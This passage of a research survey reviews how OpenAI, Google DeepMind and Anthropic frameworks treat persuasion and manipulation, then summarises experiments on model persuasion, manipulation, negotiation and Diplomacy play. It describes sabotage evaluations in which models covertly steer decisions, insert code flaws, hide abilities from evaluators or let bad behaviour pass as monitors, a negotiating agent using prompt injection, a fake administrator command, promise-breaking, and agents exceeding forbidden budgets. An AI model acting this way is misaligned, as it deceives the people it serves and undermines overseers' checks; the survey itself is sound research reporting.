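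Other critics spoke to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for the *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was pursuing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology feared a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approach it.

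None of the critics offered evidence of OpenAI's motives. Some of Radsch's examples are serious but may fall short of the scale of harm that the framework covers. Bogen's worry is the hardest to dismiss because it is awkward for any company to remove a category while the relevant ability is improving.

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked *Fortune* not to name him, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. That ambiguity is a problem for a capability threshold. Almost nobody needs a model that can design a pathogen, so few people would lose anything useful if that ability were restricted, but the skill used to persuade a voter to believe a lie can also be used to persuade a patient to take medicine. A company could reasonably prefer to restrict harmful uses of persuasion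 rather than the ability itself. It would still be useful to know how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

### Manipulation returns

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in identified high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. They said the threshold builds on the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new manipulation tests that include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

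The current version, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends the same level of security against model theft as for weapons and hacking. The company argues that more costly protection isn't justified because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI's rule about instantaneous harm is based on much the same observation about speed, but the rule helps to exclude manipulation from tracking instead of limiting the cost of safeguards.

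In April, Google DeepMind also added a lower tier of tracked levels, meant to catch significant harm before it becomes severe. This tier has one level for weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness", but none for manipulation or hacking. Google DeepMind has dropped its 2024 autonomy category, which covered flexible action over long time horizons, and now treats agency as a consideration in every category.

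Google DeepMind has said little about how it chooses which abilities to track. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), found that the company credits "early research" for its list of risks but describes no formal method for choosing them. A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research group, likewise wrote in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company could justify its choice of levels better. Outsiders therefore cannot tell why the company added manipulation in 2025 and not in 2024, or what evidence would lead it to add another social ability.

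European rules added to the pressure to track manipulation, since the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework in which an imaginary developer assesses all four. An earlier METR sample, based mainly on the code's third draft, also included manipulation. The drafting was contentious, and Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy that testing for disinformation and harm to democracy had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

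On May 28, OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as an explanation of how it meets European and Californian requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four of the code's risks. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations and election interference.

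OpenAI sets out three tiers of rising capability each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, with a description and examples for every tier. The hacking tiers run from help equivalent to public resources up to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It writes that its approach there is exploratory and may change substantially, and that measures such as monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

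Manipulation is back on OpenAI's list, but no level of manipulative skill triggers any action. Unlike a laboratory test, monitoring can catch real campaigns with real audiences. But it finds a danger only after people have access to the model, and a company cannot monitor copies that others run on their own computers.

Others test for these abilities before anything goes wrong. The 2026 report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* evaluates seven areas, three of them social: persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, and collusion between models. It finds that reasoning models are considerably better at persuasion than earlier generations. Such tests may not yet support a firm threshold, but they weaken the argument for not measuring these abilities at all.

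### Anthropic and California

Anthropic has left persuasion out of its main policy for a different reason from OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considers the ability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Fourteen months later, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

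Ease of measurement seems to affect which abilities safety frameworks track more than the definition of harm does. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk broadly, as the most severe potential harms, including the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could presumably cover a political takeover. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess.

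But an ability's absence from the policy is weak evidence that Anthropic considers it harmless. The policy has no threshold for hacking either, and the company clearly takes hacking seriously. It also tests for influence operations, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to satisfy regulators, lists both hacking and manipulation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When Anthropic announced its framework for the law in December 2025, it listed hacking, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation and described the document as its response to SB 53 and other regulations. Manipulation was probably added because of the European code rather than the California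 law.

OpenAI also has to satisfy both sets of rules, and its governance framework covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in its Preparedness Framework. The single-incident requirement still suits an explosion or a cyberattack better than a gradual change in what people believe, because a propaganda campaign has no single incident. A large fraud might count as one, and OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes extortion and theft by a model acting on its own.

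Anthropic's proposals for future law are closer to its voluntary policy than to its compliance document. In 2026 it called for mandatory tests for four catastrophic risks. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, an article in The Next Web, lists these as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. The list does not include manipulation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks currently cover manipulation mainly where regulation applies, while Google DeepMind includes it in the same framework as the other risks it tracks.

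### Why thresholds rarely combine abilities

Deception and long-term planning have fared better than persuasion, as the main documents in force show.

| Document | Manipulating people | Deceiving or evading overseers | Acting alone for long periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not covered | Research category | Research category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Named, with no levels | Part of three loss-of-control tiers | Part of the same tiers |
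| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | One exploratory threshold | One tracked level | No separate level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold | Part of the threshold for misaligned AI | Autonomy is part of the same threshold |

The four documents mostly treat deception as something a model might do to its own developer, and much less as something it might do to outsiders such as a bank clerk or a minister. OpenAI's governance framework comes closest to covering strategy against an opponent. In its top tier for loss of control, a model can gain resources "against active countermeasures" while carrying out detailed plans and avoiding detection. None of the four documents sets a level for negotiation, coalition building or deception detection.

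These abilities might matter most in combination. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous abilities at once and called for research on which combinations would be worst. A team at Anthropic tried to build thresholds around such combinations. In his talk *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud described what went wrong with that attempt.

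The team began with narrow tasks like those Google DeepMind had used, such as persuading someone to give $20 to charity. Duvenaud found that these tasks could be trivial or impossible depending on the setup. Misleading a novice who trusts the model is easy, but misleading an expert may be very hard. Nobody knew how much expertise a real attacker would have to overcome, or even which part of a real attack would be difficult.

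The team then had to use the scores to decide whether a model was dangerous. It considered treating a model as dangerous if it had certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability together. Duvenaud said that combining the abilities became "a big mess" and that the team could not defend the resulting arguments.

A simple calculation shows part of the difficulty. Suppose that an attack requires a model to break into a system, plan the operation and trick an employee, and that it succeeds at these steps independently with probabilities *h*, *p* and *s*. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

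*h* × *p* × *s*

A model with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 succeeds one time in ten, and so does a model with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The two are equally dangerous, but a threshold of 0.3 for social engineering would flag only the second. The formula also stops applying if the first model finds a way into the system that involves no employee, because *s* then drops out and the model's chance of success rises from 10% to 40%. Evaluators would need a reliable score for each ability and a good account of how attackers can substitute one ability for another.

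After months of revision, the team settled on four tests of sabotage. In the first, a model helps a person make a decision and tries to steer them to the wrong choice without looking suspicious. In the second, it slips flaws into code while appearing to improve it. The other two test whether a model can hide dangerous abilities from evaluators and whether it can let bad behavior through when it is supposed to be monitoring for it. Each test gives the model a fairly realistic job, and the first two include an overseer who looks for anything suspicious. In the decision test, models led people to worse choices, but people also found those models somewhat more suspicious.

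To set a threshold from these results, the team simulated a year of use with hundreds of thousands of interactions and worked backward to an acceptable rate of sabotage. That rate is very low because there are so many interactions. A model that succeeded once in every 100,000 interactions would succeed about three times in a year with 300,000. Few experiments with human participants could detect a rate that low directly.

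Other thresholds describe a complete result, so nobody has to combine separate scores for its parts. OpenAI's high level for cybersecurity, for example, includes automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. But the test then measures only the abilities its setting requires. If the setting is a simulated computer network with no employees, a model that is good at tricking people gets no credit for that ability.

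Duvenaud himself doubted that the sabotage tests measured the hardest part of an attack. He cited the view of Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that the hard part of a large attack is waiting long enough before striking. The team based its statistics on exchanges of roughly one interaction each, so a model had almost no opportunity to wait.

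## How well do models persuade and manipulate people?

Researchers have measured persuasion more thoroughly than any other social ability, in randomized experiments with tens of thousands of people. In a typical experiment, a participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chats by text with a model that argues for one side, and then rates the statement again. A control group chats about something neutral instead. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

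### Models against human persuaders

In 2025, models seemed to be about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no significant difference overall. But there were few studies, and the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for 82% of the variation between their results. This average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a recent model can be in a long conversation.

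*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human opponents. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
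| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
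| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | About 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performer in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000. The models still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points in the experiment that included both. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect above the models' average.

Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Under these limits, the models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims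 did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

The models out-argued world champions mostly by recalling and typing more, which is closer to academic skill than to reading people. Their advantage might be smaller on the phone or face to face, where people don't have to type. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and the experiments included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

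### What makes a model more persuasive

Early results suggested that making models bigger would soon add little to their persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on American policy issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The messages' persuasive effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of values it learns in training). Each doubling in size therefore added about 0.9 points, whether from 7 to 14 billion parameters or from 300 to 600 billion.

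Hackenburg and colleagues also found a likely reason. Larger models more reliably wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, which suggested a ceiling of roughly 12 points for single messages.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers then compared the factors that might make a model more persuasive.

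| Factor | Comparison | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 |
| The developer's post-training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Post-training for persuasion | Open models with and without a system that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
| Prompting | Instructions to use facts, against instructions just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
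| Personalization | With and without information about the participant | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. Among models with identical post-training (the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text), the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. But among the companies' own models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness, and the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. A developer therefore cannot infer how persuasive a new release is from its size, or even from tests of an earlier version of the same model.

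Post-training for persuasion also helped small models catch up. The team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.63 points on average to the leading companies' models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. Copying the style of successful conversations did not significantly help.

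Persuasion again rose with the number of checkable claims a model made. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. But models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive.

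The team estimated a maximum effect of 15.9 points with the best model, prompt and training combined, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed. The overall effect is above the ceiling suggested for single messages. In conversation, models instructed to use facts averaged 10.6 points in the 2025 experiments and about 12.9 in the 2026 ones, though debaters had chosen the later issues because they were easy to argue. These figures show neither a clear ceiling nor a sudden jump. If people are persuaded by the volume of information, the limit may be how much they can read, and faster or larger models would not raise it.

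### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

These experiments all measure persuasion without distinguishing honest argument from trickery. Google DeepMind, whose safety framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, tried to separate the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

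Participants chose between supporting and opposing a policy, between a safe and a risky investment fund, or between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favored one option, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In one version, the model had a covert goal but was told not to deceive or invent information. In the other, it was also told to use specific manipulative techniques.

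Participants then stated their view again and decided whether to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask for expert advice, or put a small bonus into a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants learned this only afterward. The table gives rounded percentages calculated from the published counts. The rows on switching include only people who had started on the other side.

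| Outcome | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
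| Health: gave up bonus for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome among people who talked to the model with the odds among people who read the cards. For the model told to manipulate, the odds ratio for switching was about 3.4 in finance, 2.1 in policy and 1.4 in health. For investing the bonus it was only about 1.5, and finance was the only area in which the model had a significant effect on what people did with their money. Because the cards were one-sided too, these figures measure the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided cards, and an experiment without the cards might find larger effects.

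Results in one setting poorly predicted results in another. In health, the model with a covert goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The health cards looked like customer reviews, which may have made them unusually convincing, and participants found the model repetitive. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, King (2026) concludes that manipulation needs to be tested separately in each high-stakes area.

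The researchers also counted eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome.

Part of the explanation may be that some cues backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups and doubts about outside sources were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Both versions could also argue from facts, which probably accounted for most of the change in belief. The counts of these cues are also uncertain, because the second model that produced them agreed with human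 labels 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult.

A count of cues measures a model's propensity to manipulate but is weak evidence of its ability. A refusal test has the same limit. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request to argue for clearly harmful acts, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused nearly all of them. Kowal and colleagues also point out that in Google's earlier tests, Gemini 3 Pro's average odds of reversing someone's view were more than twice those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reported no evidence that the newer model was more effective, but the samples were too small to rule it out.

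### From changed opinion to changed action

A model that changes opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations with a model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organization behind the petition by about 5% of the bonus participants were offered.

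The AI's effect on people's opinions was only weakly correlated with its effect on signatures: the correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Arguing with facts changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model mix techniques, such as helping people plan exactly when to act and starting with small commitments, increased signing by 23.7 points.

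With only 15 and 8 conditions, these correlations are imprecise. All the strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to correlate. The split is more believable, though, because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. A safety test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at getting supporters to act.

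Models can also raise money better than professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Both results concern small actions for causes that many people already like.

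### Acting against one's own interest

OpenAI's old framework reserved its critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Studies that measure survey answers or support for a good cause's petition don't test that. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In the study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

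People working alone got 70.2% of the quiz questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a person argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. The quiz takers did not know whether their partner was human, but they knew the advice might be unhelpful. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders overall, although it was better at misleading quiz takers. That comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment.

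This is evidence that a model can talk people into choices that cost them money. They made those choices because they believed something false, as fraud victims do. None of these experiments test the harder task of persuading someone who understands the consequences, such as an employee who knows that sharing a password breaks the rules and could get them fired.

The quiz takers also grew more wary of Claude. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in how often people followed its advice, but lost about one point with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After participants saw through one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who saw through a human persuader did not become significantly more resistant. This wariness would be much less of a problem for a model that can use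 a new identity for each victim than for one that has to mislead the same colleague for months.

Participants could give away only small sums, at most £4 in the petition experiments and about £3 in Google DeepMind's. Even with so little at stake, the model did not significantly increase the share of people who paid for a supplement trial. No one has published an experiment in which a model tries to get people to hand over their savings or betray an employer, because researchers can't ethically cause such losses. The experiments therefore tested persuasion far below OpenAI's critical level, and they don't show whether models can reach it.

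### Lasting effects and ordinary use

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When participants who had talked to newer models and expert persuaders were surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading is a serious problem for a movement that needs loyal supporters, but it hardly matters to someone who needs a single payment or a vote the next day.

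All these experiments also guarantee that participants have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial product and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

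Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The models were clearly capable of persuasion, so the difference came from the setting.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to influence never saw a mention, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Its arguments were also brief, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose earlier chats offered more chances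 to mention basic income were no more persuaded. Participants also noticed something, as they rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

A determined company could do more than this, because the researchers told the model to be discreet and changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade. They also studied a company that steers its own users, who are busy with other things. A fraudster, recruiter or campaign that contacts people directly does not have to wait for the right subject to come up, but it does have to get a stranger to reply.

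## How well do models negotiate and build coalitions?

Researchers have mostly tested negotiation and coalition building by having models bargain with one another over prices, jobs or territory on a game board. Fewer tests involve people, and those are far smaller than the persuasion experiments.

### What a negotiation test measures

Suppose someone selling a used bicycle already has an offer of $60, and a new buyer could get a similar one elsewhere for $100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still make a deal. Any price between the two leaves both better off than walking away, and negotiation researchers call this range the zone of possible agreement. At $85, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $15.

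Value created is the sum of the two gains, here $40. Value claimed is one side's share of that sum, here 62.5% for the seller. When price is the only issue, every deal in the zone creates the same $40, so only the shares can vary.

Now suppose delivery is worth $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $10. If they agree on $95 with delivery, the seller gains 95 − 60 − 10 = $25 and the buyer gains 100 + 30 − 95 = $35. The total gain rises to $60, but the seller's share falls to about 42%, even though the seller earns the same amount as before. A test that scored only shares would therefore penalize the seller for finding a better deal.

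Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of negotiation tests from Yale, define the share in general terms. If a deal is worth *u* to one side, and that side would get *b* by walking away, then

share = (*u* − *b*) / (sum of both sides' gains)

They report value created as a percentage of the most the two sides could have created. If the seller's reservation price were $110, no price would be acceptable to both sides, and a good negotiator would walk away. Some models can't reliably do this, and Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested for it as one of several checks that narrowed 326 models to 13.

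### Models bargaining with models

Researchers at MIT ran a competition that shows how much a model's negotiating depends on its instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write prompts for a negotiating agent. The agents all used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over a chair, a lease and a job.

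Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, and so earned more in the lease and job negotiations, but they got worse terms in the deals they made. Agents with more dominant prompts got better terms but created less value. These are correlations, and the warmer prompts may also have been better in other ways.

The best all-round agent wrote out an analysis of its goals, price limits and opponent before it started bargaining. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means putting commands in a message so that the model reading it follows them as instructions. It got opponents to reveal what they would accept, then pushed for that. A person would not obey such a command, so a high score against other models can overstate bargaining skill. People also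 negotiated with the agents 1,550 times, but Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that they needed at least 100 of these negotiations per agent to rank the agents reliably.

When two models of unequal ability bargain, the weaker one gets a worse price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both sides, weaker sellers facing it got 7% to 14% less for the same goods, and weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones bargained better in both roles.

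Some models also made deals that their instructions forbade. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget about 12% of the time and o3 about 3%. Buyers with bigger budgets bargained less hard, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price.

Anthropic found a similar gap with real belongings. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell for them for a week in December 2025. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees exchanged goods based on only one all-Opus run, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

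Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees did not seem to notice. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other preferred their Haiku results. If people can't tell when their own agent has bargained badly, developers can't rely on complaints to measure the gap.

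Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its sales or prices. The MIT results may have been different because contestants could test and revise whole strategies, while the employees made brief requests in interviews that lasted less than ten minutes.

An agent in a market also has to choose whom to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for 100 customers ordered from agents for 300 businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers showed them the three businesses that best matched each request. Models did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when searches returned more results. Going from three results to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

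The models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. These are failures to compare offers rather than to haggle, so a test with a single opponent would miss them.

### Models against trained negotiators

Zhu, Cui and colleagues also tested GPT-5 against MBA students who had just taken a negotiation course. Earlier research suggests that students at this level do about as well as professional negotiators. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the value. The students were always the sellers, though, so some of GPT-5's lead may come from being the buyer.

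The students did better in a job negotiation over several issues, for which they had received extra coaching. Over 40 sessions, they claimed 53.8% of the value and GPT-5 claimed 46.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few sessions the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of a few points.

The researchers measured value created by having 23 pairs of students negotiate a similar job offer, and having pairs of copies of each model do the same. They then repeated the model negotiations with a harness, software that prompted the model to track what each side wanted and plan each round.

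| Negotiators | Value created, without harness | Value created, with harness |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 87.4% | Not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than the students, but no model did significantly worse with it. An evaluator who didn't use the harness would have concluded that one of the strongest models of late 2025 negotiated worse than a business student. But two copies of the same model may agree unusually easily, so these figures are weaker evidence of how much value a model would create with an unfamiliar partner.

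Lying helped only a little when different models bargained with each other. Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimate that, against the same honest opponent, a model that always lied would claim about three percentage points more of the value than one that never lied.

### Diplomacy, from Cicero to ordinary language models

Most research on coalitions uses the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They talk between moves, often in private, then all submit their orders at once, and no rule requires them to keep their promises. One player's army can support another's attack, so two players can take territory that neither could take alone.

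Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a small language model trained on human games with planning algorithms for choosing moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributed Cicero's success mainly to strategy rather than communication. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that an AI can negotiate as well as people.

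Another Meta system from 2022, Diplodocus, played a version of Diplomacy that forbids talking. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an experienced player recalls that it often abandoned areas people would think vital and pushed into ones easier to defend, with very good results. If a program can win at Diplomacy without talking, a high score in the full game is weak evidence that it can build coalitions.

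Duffy and colleagues built software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy without special training, by describing the board in text and listing the legal moves. Each model played as France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score added up how long the model survived, how much territory it held and, if it won, how early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Kimi K2 second with 40.6, while the smallest models scored around 30. The leaders' margins of error were about three points, so the order at the top is uncertain.

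In a version of the game without any talking, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, compared with an insignificant 0.65 in the full game. In the full game, o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that this made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. If they are right, being good at keeping allies can lower a model's score.

The researchers also tracked promises in eight Diplomacy games for each of four models, and the models broke between 35% and 51% of them. Coalitions in Diplomacy depend on promises to support another player's units, but the models broke 66% to 76% of these. Some of these failures were probably due to incompetence rather than betrayal, because the models often wrote invalid support orders.

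In a separate experiment, one isolated player had to win over six hostile ones, all of them copies of Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command shifted the other players' attitudes more than twice as far as the best of these. This again shows that a model can beat other models with tricks that would be useless on people.

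Prompts mattered here as well. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small to attack relentlessly, it won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. According to Every's article on the same project, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, similar prompts turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender".

### Alliances that have to end

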